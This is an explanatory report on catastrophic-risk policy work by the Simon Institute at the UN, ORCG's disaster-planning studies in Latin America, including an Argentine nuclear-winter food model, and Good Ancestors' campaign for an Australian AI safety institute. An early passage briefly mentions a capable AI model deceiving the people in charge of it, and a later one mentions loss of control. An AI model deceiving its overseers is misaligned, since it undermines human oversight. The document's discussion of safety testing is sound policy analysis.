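- safety standards that work across countries without being identical.

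The argument holds better for incident reports, which would help both camps, than for audits, which would help both only if auditors tested for both problems. A test of whether a hiring model treats women fairly does not show whether a more capable model would deceive the people in charge of it. When money for testing is short, the two camps are likely to disagree about what to test first.

The diplomats who led the talks published a first version of the Compact, the "zero draft", in April 2024. Its opening paragraphs, which Sorina Teleanu reproduces in *Global Digital Compact*, treat the "missed use" of digital technology as a harm alongside its misuse. India's representative had made a similar point to Stauffer a year earlier. According to Sebastian Schmidt's *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (2024), the institute praised the draft for going beyond vague principles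 and proposing four new bodies or mechanisms. It also wanted several additions, including an agreement on red lines, thresholds beyond which the risk from an AI system would be unacceptable, and a distinction between narrow and advanced AI. The distinction would let governments strictly control the most powerful general systems while still helping a poor country to obtain, say, a program that recognises crop disease. The institute also objected that the draft did not settle where and how countries would make decisions about AI.

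### What governments adopted

On 22 September 2024 governments adopted the Pact for the Future in New York, with the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations as annexes. None of the three is a treaty. The table compares them with what the institute had sought since 2022. An entry marked "adopted" does not mean the institute caused the result, since many others had asked for the same things.

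| What the institute sought | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existential risk in the UN's account of the world | The Pact's opening warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" | Adopted, as a description |
| A declaration that includes people born after 2100 | A declaration covering generations that do not yet exist, with no end date | Adopted |
| A special envoy for future generations | The Declaration leaves the appointment to the Secretary-General | Weakened |
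| A more ambitious Futures Lab | The UN had a Futures Lab network by 2023, a year before the Pact | Went ahead separately |
| An emergency platform (Guterres's proposal, to which the institute and ORCG replied) | The Secretary-General is to consider a stronger response to shocks "within existing authorities" | Dropped by name |
| Common safety standards for AI | The Compact calls on standards bodies to develop compatible AI standards | Adopted, as a request |
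| Scholarships and training in AI | General support for training, with voluntary funding | Weakened |
| An international forum for AI auditors | Nothing comparable | Dropped |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Only the exchange of good practice | Dropped |
| Red lines for AI | None | Dropped |
| A place to decide on AI | A scientific panel and a forum for discussion | Weakened |

Governments mostly accepted language about the future but resisted giving UN officials more power or imposing specific duties on states or companies. The emergency platform is the clearest case. The phrase "within existing authorities" means the Secretary-General gains no new power in a crisis, and the Pact also requires him to consult member states.

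Russia objected most openly. Just before the vote it proposed an amendment saying that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, asked the General Assembly not to consider it, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia's argument was about sovereignty, as its complaint about elites had been two years earlier. Although neither objection was aimed at the idea of protecting future people, both could have been raised against an envoy or an emergency platform, because these would give a larger role to officials whom governments do not directly control.

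Poorer countries had other concerns, chiefly money. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, identifies financing as a key point throughout the talks on the Compact. Alison Gillwald, who heads the policy research centre Research ICT Africa, told Tech Policy Press in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* that the final version showed a "significant erosion" of principles of equity and redress. Longtermists and developing countries therefore each lost some of what they had wanted. In the negotiations on the Declaration, governments contested every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024).

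Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reported that the Declaration recommended appointing an envoy for future generations, and in October 2024 the UN announced at a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would do so. A year later campaigners were still asking for the appointment. The School of International Futures, a British non-profit that helps governments to plan ahead, put the envoy among its five recommendations in *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, alongside better information for national ministries and seed money for projects in poorer countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will not be obliged to keep the promise. Governments are due to review the Pact and its annexes in 2028.

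The Declaration is also where longtermists and older campaigners for future generations worked most closely together. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), from Oxford's school of government, proposed such a text. Its four authors included Ord and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who heads the American think tank New America. The paper opened with war, floods, poverty and hunger, problems that diplomats already recognised.

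### The AI panel and the Global Dialogue

The proposals on AI went further than those on future generations. In the Compact, governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would carry out "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The Simon Institute had asked for neither in its 2023 submission but took up both after diplomats proposed them, much as it had always planned to use policy windows that others opened.

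The Compact settled little beyond the bodies' existence. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2025) observed that most of the Compact's new mechanisms, including these two, still lacked details on design, leadership and funding. These details matter. If governments could choose the panel's members directly and edit its findings line by line, a country with large AI companies could remove any sentence that suggested a need for regulation. But if the experts were wholly independent, governments might find the reports easy to ignore. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Guterres had in mind as a partial model for his risk report, has governments approve its summaries line by line. This slows the work but makes it harder for them to disown the result.

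The General Assembly settled the design in resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who do not represent their countries. It produces a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may estimate how likely a danger is but may not tell governments what to do about it. They present the report at the Dialogue, where governments discuss AI and share experience but make no binding decisions. The resolution covers only non-military AI, which excludes some of the dangers that worry longtermists most, such as the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons.

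These institutions have little power, but they still met opposition. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and competence. The vote shows that the panel has broad support, but also that the UN will find it hard to influence the companies that build frontier AI, most of which are American.

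### Training diplomats

The Simon Institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023. According to Digital Watch, the institute responded to successive drafts of the Compact throughout 2024, and in 2025 it made recommendations, including a report, on how to structure the panel and the Dialogue. It also ran workshops for the diplomats negotiating the two bodies.

Its other main activity is teaching. It has given a three-part series of briefings to national missions in Geneva and courses in English and French to missions in New York. It has also demonstrated AI systems live. Its briefings for diplomats have covered compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs, and how countries without an AI industry might share in the benefits. It earlier ran workshops on foresight, including one with the UN's Futures Lab network in September 2023.

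Training diplomats fits the institute's original theory that officials lack the time and tools to think about extreme risks. A small country's mission may have one diplomat covering telecommunications, trade and AI, and her vote on the panel's design counts as much as that of a delegate whose country has an AI ministry. A day's course could well change how she understands the question, but the institute also has views on what she should decide, so she is learning partly from an interested party. That is common in Geneva, where companies and campaign groups also brief diplomats. The record lists what the institute taught, but not what diplomats did differently afterwards.

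Some of the institute's work is private. The GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, a notice for an event in Washington, credits the institute with "facilitating direct discussions with China" on AI governance, as well as with support for the panel. The notice is weak evidence and gives no date, participants or results for the discussions. If they took place, they would answer one objection to the institute's early work, that great powers prefer to settle dangerous matters directly with each other. Experts meeting informally can explore what two governments might accept before either has to commit.

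### Geneva in 2026 and 2027

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Six months earlier, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had in effect warned against a meeting of unconnected speeches. It proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap for AI governance, with agreed priorities and a fixed sequence of steps, through a process open to companies and civil society as well as governments. The centre proposed this because national rules on AI were multiplying. A roadmap would give each session something to build on, but it would also require governments to agree on priorities, which had been the hardest part of the Compact talks. A company that wants access to markets and a government that wants its own computing centres can both support AI governance and still disagree about what to do first.

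The resolution schedules the second session for New York in 2027, when governments are also due to review the Compact. Switzerland will host a separate AI summit in Geneva that year. The summit is part of a series that Britain started in 2023 with a meeting on the safety of frontier AI, and follows the one India held in New Delhi in February 2026. The host government sets the agenda of these summits and can invite companies on much the same terms as states. The Swiss summit is unusually accessible to the Simon Institute because it will take place in the institute's own city, under a government that has already worked with it.

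The institute will compete with Diplo, a foundation that has trained diplomats in internet policy for decades. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes how Diplo is preparing for the same summit with research and courses. Its students learn about AI by building AI tools, and it treats the technology as a question for society rather than as a race. Diplomats can now learn about AI from several organisations, most of which do not put extinction first.

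## Spanish-speaking countries: catastrophic risk as a task for disaster agencies

ORCG approached the national offices that already prepare for earthquakes, floods and eruptions, while the Simon Institute worked on texts that diplomats negotiate in Geneva and New York. All 19 Latin American countries that ORCG studied have a disaster-management system of some kind, usually with its own law and committees in provinces and towns. Many also have a national plan that they renew every few years. A group that wants a government to prepare for a nuclear winter can therefore ask it to add a chapter to an existing plan, which officials can grant more easily than a new law or agency.

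### ORCG's approach

ORCG began in February 2023 and calls itself a science-diplomacy organisation, meaning that it connects decision-makers with experts and publishes evidence for them to use. In its first nine months, according to Torres and colleagues, it produced four reports and four academic articles. ORCG hopes that publishing in recognised journals will raise its standing with officials. In the same period it also built contacts with UNDRR's regional office and with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean.

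ORCG's theory of change has five stages. The group first uses a policy window to get a subject onto an institution's agenda. It then explains the risk to the relevant officials, tries to get its proposals into laws or national plans, checks whether the government carries them out, and encourages other countries to copy them.

ORCG argues that only a body that specialises in the region can do this well, because proposals have to suit each country's institutions and resources, and generic advice can backfire. It adds that officials listen more readily to people they have met several times. ORCG counts 20 countries and about 680 million people in its area, and presents their common language as an advantage. The count includes Brazil, where more than 200 million people speak Portuguese, so only about two-thirds of the total speak Spanish.

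ORCG chooses where to work by considering where a threat might start, who would suffer most from it, and who is unusually well placed to deal with it. It scores countries on several indicators, consults experts, and considers the political will it finds in meetings. Argentina and Uruguay could probably still grow food in a nuclear winter. Central and South America are among the regions most likely to produce new infectious diseases, and Brazil and Argentina together have three laboratories that work at the highest level of biological containment. Spain held the presidency of the EU Council during the final negotiations on the EU's AI law. Latin American governments also have a record on disarmament. Their 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a large populated region, and in February 2023 nearly all of them called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

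Not all of these are advantages. Argentina has fertile land that other countries would need, whereas Guatemala has a hazard that other countries would like it to contain, which is harder to ask of a poorer government. ORCG also reasoned that if it could find so many opportunities in nine months, there must be many more in regions that others neglect. That is a fair inference about the supply of ideas, but an agency needs far more resources to act on an opportunity than a researcher needs to find one. At the end of 2023, ORCG did not claim that any government had yet put one of its proposals into practice.

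### Feeding Argentina without sunlight

ORCG's first project shows its method in the most detail. *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* appeared in April 2023 under the group's earlier name, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. ORCG worked on it with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people when harvests fail worldwide. One of the project's lead researchers, Juan García Martínez, belongs to both organisations. A journal version by Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, followed in July 2024.

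The subject is an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which soot or ash blocks sunlight and harvests collapse. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly chance of each possible cause: about 1% for nuclear war, 0.01% for a supervolcano eruption, and 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet impact. On those figures, the chance of a nuclear war during a 2024–2030 disaster plan is about 7%, and the chance of a supervolcano eruption is less than 0.1%. Food stocks would run out months into a cold period that would last for years.

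In the study's main scenario, 150 million tonnes of soot enter the atmosphere, the top of the range of 5 to 150 million that climate modellers consider. According to the research that Riesgos Catastróficos Globales summarises, the planet would cool by 7 to 15°C, rainfall would drop by 20 to 70%, and the world's crops would supply 80 to 90% fewer calories. About three-quarters of humanity could starve within two years.

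Countries in the temperate south would suffer less in a nuclear winter. The researchers compared Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America by supply chain resilience, political stability, government effectiveness and ability to feed themselves in such a winter. They identified Argentina, Uruguay and Chile as priorities, and picked Argentina because it could produce the most food.

The table gives the results of Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues. The calculation assumes that each person needs 2,100 kilocalories per day. The second row is the sum of the 3,300 kilocalories they say the catastrophe would remove and the 1,500 that would remain.

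| Situation | Kilocalories per person per day | Compared with need |
|---|---|---|
| Today, counting every crop as human food | About 28,000 | 13 times |
| Today, after farms and factories turn much of the crop into meat, milk and biofuel | About 4,800 | 2.3 times |
| 150 million tonnes of soot, with crops used as they are today | 1,500 | 71% |
| The same, but people eat the crops that now go to animals and biofuel | About 7,800 | 3.7 times |
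| The same, plus relocated crops, seaweed and factory-made food | Between 7,800 and 14,000 | About 4 times |
| The same, plus greenhouses and nearly double the cropland | About 14,000 | 6.7 times |

Most of the extra food would come from giving people the crops that now go to livestock and biofuel. An animal eats many more calories than its meat contains, so a country that feeds grain to livestock has a large reserve of food that isn't normally counted. If Argentina stopped breeding animals for meat, slaughtered existing herds quickly and closed its biofuel plants, its people would have about five times as much to eat as if it carried on as usual. Dairy cows could live on straw and other plant waste that people cannot digest.

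Farmers would also have to start moving crops at once. Soybeans tolerate cold poorly, so potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and hardy northern varieties of maize would replace them. The most ambitious version increases cropland from 37 million to 72 million hectares over three years and covers all of the country's irrigated land with simple greenhouses. Paper mills would switch to making sugar from wood and crop waste, and new factories would make protein from microbes that feed on methane. In the model, these industrial foods are used as animal feed and supply only about 200 kilocalories per person per day from month 15 to month 35.

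Other proposals concern food and water. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales advised the government to plan for rationing, store more water, keep trade open, and publish its emergency plan to reduce panic and hoarding. It also suggested that the state buy harvests in advance at a guaranteed minimum price. Farmers who have always grown soybeans might then risk planting potatoes, because they would know the minimum price before sowing.

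Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues concluded that with these changes Argentina could avoid famine and keep exporting food, with surpluses that could save almost 300 million people. That figure looks slightly high, because 14,000 kilocalories a day for each of Argentina's 46 million or so people would feed roughly 300 million in total, including the Argentines.

### What the result depends on

The famine in the third row of the table depends on the assumption that Argentina would keep raising animals and making biofuel while its people starved. The model assumes that farmers would slaughter many animals early, halving their use of feed, but real farmers and factories would also respond to prices. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales itself doubted that biofuel plants could compete once maize and soybeans became very expensive. If so, the market would achieve part of what the study attributes to planning.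 A plan would still matter, because foreign buyers could outbid poor Argentines for food.

The estimated size of the famine also changed between the two versions. In the 2023 version, production without any changes would barely cover the population's minimum needs, and redirecting feed would almost triple the supply. In the 2024 version, unchanged production would feed only 71% of people, and redirecting feed would increase the supply nearly sixfold. Both versions support the advice, but the contrast between famine and plenty depends on how the model is built.

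Both also took their harvest losses from a 2022 study by climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues. It estimated that 1.2 million Argentines would starve in the second year after the largest war if trade stopped and the country kept feeding its livestock as before, but that nobody there would starve if people ate half of that feed. After smaller wars, which produced up to 47 million tonnes of soot, nobody in Argentina starved even without that change. A plan would therefore matter to Argentines mainly after the largest war. After a smaller one, Argentina's surplus would mainly benefit people in other countries, which is a less persuasive reason to give an Argentine finance minister.

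The model calculates how to use stored food and new harvests each month to save the most lives, and it divides the food equally among everyone. No government has that much information or can count on that much obedience. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues acknowledged that people might hoard, and that Argentina's provinces have their own constitutions and their own rules on land, the environment and disasters. An order from the capital to slaughter cattle would need the cooperation of provinces that depend on cattle.

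Imports are another weak point. Argentina used 5 million tonnes of fertiliser in 2020 but made only 2.3 million. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales suggested obtaining more from Peru, Brazil and the United States. However, a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the sky would almost certainly involve the United States, and its factories and ports might be destroyed. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues left the effects of different degrees of industrial damage for later research.

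One recommendation would require Argentina to expand its greenhouses from 6,500 to about 2.3 million hectares in two years, or more than 3,000 hectares a day. The estimates for new cropland assume that poor pasture would yield as much as the best fields, although the researchers conceded that it might not. Their simplest calculation is less optimistic. Counting only the five main crops, on the land they now occupy and at the yields of the worst year, they found enough food for 1.5 times the population. This would feed Argentina but leave much less to export.

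The study's firmest finding is that Argentina could probably feed itself if it stopped giving grain to animals quickly enough. Exporting food would require nearly everything else to go well, and the government would have to send food abroad while its own citizens were on rations. Exports would help pay for fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, and might keep hungry neighbours from crossing the border, but Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues said that nobody could guarantee such cooperation.

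### The chapter for Argentina's disaster plan

A 2016 law in Argentina created SINAGIR, a national disaster management system that links ministries, provinces, scientific bodies and civil society groups. Its first national plan covered 2018 to 2023 and followed the Sendai Framework. To find out who might act on their proposals, the researchers mapped the system's 18 ministries and 110 offices and chose ten priority offices, such as those that handle agricultural emergencies and civil protection.

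They also held 11 interviews. Five were with international experts, four of whom worked for ALLFED, so those interviews provided little independent judgement of the model. The Argentine interviewees were more useful on what the country could do. One marine scientist explained that Argentina had the knowledge to revive its seaweed industry but lacked trained staff, equipment and, above all, ropes.

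The timing was good because 19 technical commissions were preparing the 2024 to 2030 plan in 2023, and the government had already invited proposals from outside groups. In June, Silvia La Ruffa, SINAGIR's executive secretary and the official in charge, wrote a foreword to the food report. The foreword was not binding, but it confirmed that the national plan did not cover the loss of sunlight, which was the gap ORCG wanted to fill. La Ruffa also invited the group to register and join SINAGIR's advisory council of civil society organisations, and hoped that its recommendations would feed into the new plan.

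ORCG then wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes. According to Torres and colleagues, Technical Commission No. 7, on information and risk scenarios, incorporated it into its working manual. They list the text as an internal government document. A working manual may guide the people who draft a plan, but it gives no agency a duty or a budget. On ORCG's own five-stage scale, the chapter was past the agenda stage and approaching formal policy. The claim that the commission incorporated the chapter comes from ORCG, and La Ruffa's foreword supports the account only up to ORCG's offer of help.

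Torres and colleagues published their account on 14 December 2023, four days after Javier Milei became president on a promise of deep cuts in public spending. La Ruffa had served under the outgoing administration. ORCG has claimed a place in the manual but not in the adopted plan, including in its theory of change. ORCG (2024) included the journal paper in its review of the following year but did not mention the plan. Whether the chapter was adopted, and whether the new government used it, therefore remains unconfirmed.

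Political changes can quickly make parts of such work out of date. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues wrote that Argentina's application to join BRICS, a group of large developing economies, might affect trade in a catastrophe. By the time the journal published their paper, Milei had turned down the invitation.

### New diseases and the laboratories that study them

ORCG's work on biological risk asks more of countries where a catastrophe might begin. Its proposals for Guatemala concern emerging infectious diseases, especially those that pass from animals to people. The project found that the region had received little attention or money for the problem. ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, which draws heavily on the Guatemalan work, recommends:

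- a committee that brings together officials responsible for human and animal health, and joint training for doctors and vets;
- a shared surveillance system, to which local people can report illness by mobile phone;
- genetic sequencing of pathogens, and exchange of data with other countries;
- regular tests of meat for bacteria that resist antibiotics;
- action against wildlife trafficking and deforestation, including payments to people who protect forests.

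A vet might see several sick pigs in a village a week before a nearby clinic treats two farm workers for an unusual fever. If the vet and the clinic report to ministries that do not share data, each ministry sees a minor local problem. A shared system could connect the cases while the outbreak was still small. Measures like this would help Guatemala against ordinary diseases every year, so a health minister can support them without thinking about a worldwide catastrophe. Their usefulness against ordinary diseases also makes it difficult to tell how much they would reduce the risk of such a catastrophe, since an engineered disease could start anywhere.

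The other danger is a laboratory accident. Latin America has three laboratories at level 4, the highest level of containment, four at an enhanced version of level 3, and 37 at level 3. ORCG found that the region lacked common rules and consistent data about these laboratories. In 2024 it surveyed professionals in nine countries about their needs in biosafety, biosecurity and public health. Respondents gave priority to training programmes and stronger regulation, and complained of too little funding, government support and continuing education. ORCG recommended more investment, more international collaboration and training that certifies specific skills, and planned to contribute the findings to a global research agenda on biosafety.

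The survey is good evidence of what laboratory staff believe they lack. It does not measure how often accidents happen or how far training would prevent them, and professionals in any field tend to ask for more training and money. Still, few regulators would know where to start without such a list, and ORCG is more likely to persuade a ministry with answers from the ministry's own country than with advice from abroad.

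### The report on Latin America

The regional report applies the approach to all the disaster systems at once. ORCG published it in 2023. A new edition in 2024, with a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, brought it wide press attention. The report found that few Latin American disaster plans covered biological risk. Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics only briefly. None of the countries with the strongest AI policies had included AI in its disaster plan, and none had specific plans for feeding people after a loss of sunlight. The nearest thing to a precedent was in Costa Rica, where the disaster commission wrote an emergency plan for cyberattacks after one hit thirty public institutions in 2022.

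ORCG attributes this partly to planners' habit of concentrating on hazards they have met before, dangers inside their own borders, and the near future. It therefore recommends that national risk assessments state their assumptions, such as how many years ahead they look and how much they discount future harm. The discount rate alone can determine whether a prevention programme is worth funding. At 5% a year, a loss of $1 billion fifty years from now counts as about $87 million today, while at 1% it counts as about $608 million, so a $200 million programme to prevent it would be worth funding only at the lower rate.

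The report makes 19 recommendations. Under the most important institutional one, each ministry would be responsible for the catastrophic risks in its own field, the disaster agency would assign those responsibilities and supervise the work, and an independent commission would audit it. The agriculture ministry, for example, would prepare for a loss of sunlight, and the disaster agency would check that it had a workable plan. The disaster agency would not have to regulate laboratories or AI systems itself, but it would need enough authority to make powerful ministries cooperate.

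Other recommendations are that governments regulate AI and monitor its use in public services, rehearse responses to deliberate and accidental outbreaks, and agree with neighbouring countries to keep farm supplies moving in a crisis. ORCG also proposed insurance against catastrophic risks, backed by reinsurers and, above certain losses, by the state.

One reader, who sent ORCG a critique before commenting publicly, thought the report's historical examples did not match its subject. The report illustrates the loss of sunlight with the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which led to a "year without summer" in 1816. The reader put the deaths at no more than 250,000, perhaps one in 4,000 people alive at the time, whereas the droughts and famines of 1876 to 1879 killed 30 to 50 million. The reader also thought the definition of a global catastrophic risk was loose enough to include the 2008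 financial crisis.

The criticism is fair about scale. Tambora shows that an eruption can ruin harvests on the other side of the world, but it is weak evidence about what happens when most of the world's food disappears. Better cases would not have solved the problem, because even the famines of the 1870s killed only about 2 to 4% of humanity, far below the 10% threshold that Stauffer and colleagues had used. Anyone who argues from history about disasters of this size has to extrapolate, and disaster agencies are hard to persuade that way because they plan mostly from records of past events.

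The reader also objected that the assessment hardly mentioned Brazil and Mexico, which have more than half of the region's people and output, and that the report needed more on what governments could afford and carry out. A sharper objection concerned insurance, which works because most policyholders do not suffer a loss at the same time. A regional fund can cover an earthquake in Peru with premiums from Chile, but no fund could pay out after a catastrophe that hit every member at once.

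### Disasters, budgets and elections

ORCG had to present its case to governments that already deal with disasters often. The UN counted 1,534 disasters in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2000 and 2022, more than one a week, and they affected 190 million people. Several countries built their present disaster systems in response to a specific event, such as Hurricane Mitch in Honduras or the eruption of the Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, which buried the town of Armero. ORCG can therefore talk to experienced officials, but they have more urgent problems to deal with first.

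Governments have little money for disasters and spend most of it after they happen. ORCG cites an estimate that each dollar spent on prevention saves between four and seven dollars of response. It also explains why this estimate has so little effect: a politician who pays for prevention bears the cost now, but the disaster may not happen until somebody else holds office. The argument applies much more strongly to a nuclear winter than to a flood. A mayor who builds a flood wall may see it work within her term, while seed that a minister buys for cold-weather crops may never be needed.

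A change of government can also end a plan before anyone carries it out. By the end of 2023 the listed plans of Guatemala, Honduras and Paraguay had reached or passed their final year, and Mexico's programme ran only until 2024, when its president left office. At each renewal an outside group can propose a chapter, but the next government can also leave it out. ORCG therefore recommended commissions that are mainly technical and independent of party politics. Such bodies can keep expertise from one government to the next, but each government still decides whether to fund them.

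These conditions help explain why ORCG's reports read like those of a disaster-preparedness institute. ORCG advises communicators to connect extreme risks to current problems, use pandemics as the main example while people remember COVID-19, and offer solutions. It also warns them against relying on worst cases and suggests intermediate scenarios instead. The Argentine food study estimated smaller losses of sunlight but based its main argument on the largest.

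Some of ORCG's advice would be useful even without a global catastrophe. Water storage and guaranteed crop prices, for example, would help Argentine farmers in a drought, but equipping paper mills to make sugar would have no such everyday use. Disaster agencies are therefore likely to start with the advice that resembles their existing work, and may never adopt the rest.

ORCG's review of 2024 is the latest confirmed sign of its activity. At the time, the organisation was writing a handbook to help governments apply the OECD's framework on emerging critical risks, and was discussing joint projects to begin in 2025. Only its AI work had secure funding for the coming year.

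## Australia and New Zealand: the appeal to national interest

ORCG asks Spanish-speaking governments to cover new dangers in plans they already have. Good Ancestors mostly asks the Australian government to deal with a technology that foreign companies build, so it has to explain why Australia should act. Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people and none of the leading AI companies. By the public-good reasoning that led Stauffer and Seifert to Geneva, Australia could sensibly leave the problem to others. Good Ancestors answers that Australians would benefit at home, because people use AI more when they trust it and a government with its own experts depends less on other countries.

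### How Good Ancestors picks its issues

Good Ancestors looks for issues where it could have a large effect, a policy window is open, and the group itself can add something useful. In an inquiry into disaster funding, for example, it might mention very large volcanic eruptions if nobody else has. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on the COVID-19 response, counter-terrorism and cyber security, and also served as a senior political adviser. He sits on the boards or advisory boards of Effective Altruism Australia and of ALLFED, ORCG's partner in the Argentine food study.

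The staff usually adapt foreign research to Australian conditions, but they have recently begun research of their own, partly to gain credibility. Britain's AI Security Institute funded their work on novel AI risks, and an Australian university joined them in comparing global catastrophic risks with traditional hazards. They try to influence the government through an "outside game" of working with the media and with allies such as unions, youth advocates, animal advocates and churches, and an "inside game" of meeting ministers, members of parliament and advisers. In 2025 they reported about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as in the year before.

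The two are meant to reinforce each other. Good Ancestors has noticed "echoes", when an official remarks that similar ideas have come from somewhere else. The other source may be an ally. The Uniting Church in Australia Queensland Synod, for instance, worked with Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and another group, Global Shield, to offer its members postcards about AI and a ready-made email to the industry minister. Good Ancestors coordinates Australians for AI Safety, and Sadler is its spokesperson. An official who hears from all of them could easily overestimate how many people reached the same view separately, although the church members who sent the postcards presumably agreed with what they signed.

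### The campaign for an AI safety institute

The campaign began in July 2023, when a group of Australian experts wrote to Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, as the government prepared to regulate AI. According to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023), Husic had dismissed talk of catastrophic or existential harm as "darkly negative". *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, written for effective altruists at the time, reports that the organisers also ran online workshops to help people write submissions to the government's consultation.

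In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at an international summit on AI. The campaign's best argument was that Australia had thereby promised to create an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks, and had not done so. The promise was softer than campaigners made it sound. In the declaration, governments supported one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, so a country could do less than create an institute. The government's own account, in Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us*, describes what Australia confirmed in Seoul as a commitment to advance the science of AI safety. Still, most of the other signatories did set up institutes, which gave the government a reason to follow.

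Experts repeated the demand in August 2024, warning that lessons often come only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late with systems near or above human ability (Australians for AI Safety, 2024). In November, Sadler helped organise the first Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney, which a deputy secretary of the industry department opened (Gradient Institute, 2024). David Pocock, an independent senator, recommended an institute during a Senate inquiry that year. Neither major party took a position, according to *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, a campaign release in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

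Good Ancestors made the economic case in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), sent to the Treasury in January 2025. It put the value of AI to Australia at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030. The submission added that 69% of Australians were apprehensive about AI, the highest share in the world, and that lack of trust was the main obstacle to adoption. It also suggested that Australia could use its long experience of safety in mining, aviation and food to export technology that checks AI systems, a global market it expected to reach $276 billion by 2030. Good Ancestors proposed that the government spend between A$8 million and A$50 million a year on an institute.

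Good Ancestors compared that cost with the whole yearly benefit of AI and found it was between 0.001% and 0.1%. This makes the proposal look better than it should, because most of the benefit would arrive without an institute, and only the adoption it speeds up should count. Good Ancestors cited an estimate by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that fast adoption is worth 156% more a year than slow adoption, which matches the difference between A$115 billion and A$45 billion. An institute that cost A$50 million a year would therefore pay for itself if it closed less than a thousandth of that A$70 billion gap. That is a small share, but the argument assumes that people would hear of the institute and trust AI more because of it.

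The argument poses a problem for people mainly concerned with catastrophe. If an institute is worth funding because it speeds up adoption, its sponsors may be unhappy when it finds that a popular model is dangerous and advises people to wait. Good Ancestors would presumably answer that trust built on hiding such findings would not last. That is reasonable, but a minister facing an election in a year may care more about the short term.

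### Two requests before an election

In March 2025 Australians for AI Safety took the argument into the federal election campaign. In an open letter, it asked the next government to create an AI safety institute and pass an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Anyone could sign, though Good Ancestors especially wanted experts, public figures and people with a connection to Australia. Toby Ord, who is Australian, signed it. Australians for AI Safety also published a scorecard on its website showing where the candidates in each electorate stood, and voters could use the site to write to candidates who had not replied.

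Good Ancestors put such effort into a scorecard because forecasts gave about a 40% chance of a hung parliament, in which neither major party could govern alone. A few independents might then decide who became prime minister, and could demand policies in return for their support. An institute costing a few million dollars a year would have been an easy concession. The campaign therefore sought promises from small parties and independents as well as from Labor and the Coalition. But Labor won a large majority in May and needed no independent's vote to form a government.

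Sadler also made a national security case for the institute in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), which a security think tank published a month before the vote. He argued that because the United States was deregulating its technology companies and racing China to build machines that rival human thought, the companies were less likely to deal with dangers such as loss of control or easier access to biological weapons. Australia could not change American policy, he wrote, but it could depend less on others for technical advice, which an ally might one day use as a bargaining chip. He also suggested that "security" would be a better word than "safety" for the institute's name, as Britain had just decided.

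After the election, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replaced Husic with Tim Ayres. The campaigners sent the new ministers a white paper that repeated both requests and added others. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* reported that the new requests included holding the next international AI summit in Australia and revising the country's voluntary safety standard.

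The independents mattered more for their advocacy than for any say over who governed. In November 2025 Kate Chaney, who represents the Perth seat of Curtin, published a discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (Chaney 2025), after talking to constituents, AI developers, academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. She asked for an independent, well-funded body that would monitor risks, work with foreign institutes and developers, and lend expertise to Australian regulators, but have no regulatory powers of its own. If the consumer watchdog suspected a shopping app of misleading people, for example, the institute would test the app and the watchdog would decide what to do.

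Chaney put less weight on extinction than the longtermists had. She listed existential threats among the possible longer-term risks, after deepfakes, lost privacy and children who stop thinking for themselves. She also thought foreign institutes concentrated too much on unlikely catastrophes. The institute she proposed would test whether a new model could help someone make chemical weapons, but would also track whether chatbots played a part in suicides. She also noted in her paper that Kenya and Australia were the only members of the international network of safety institutes still without one.

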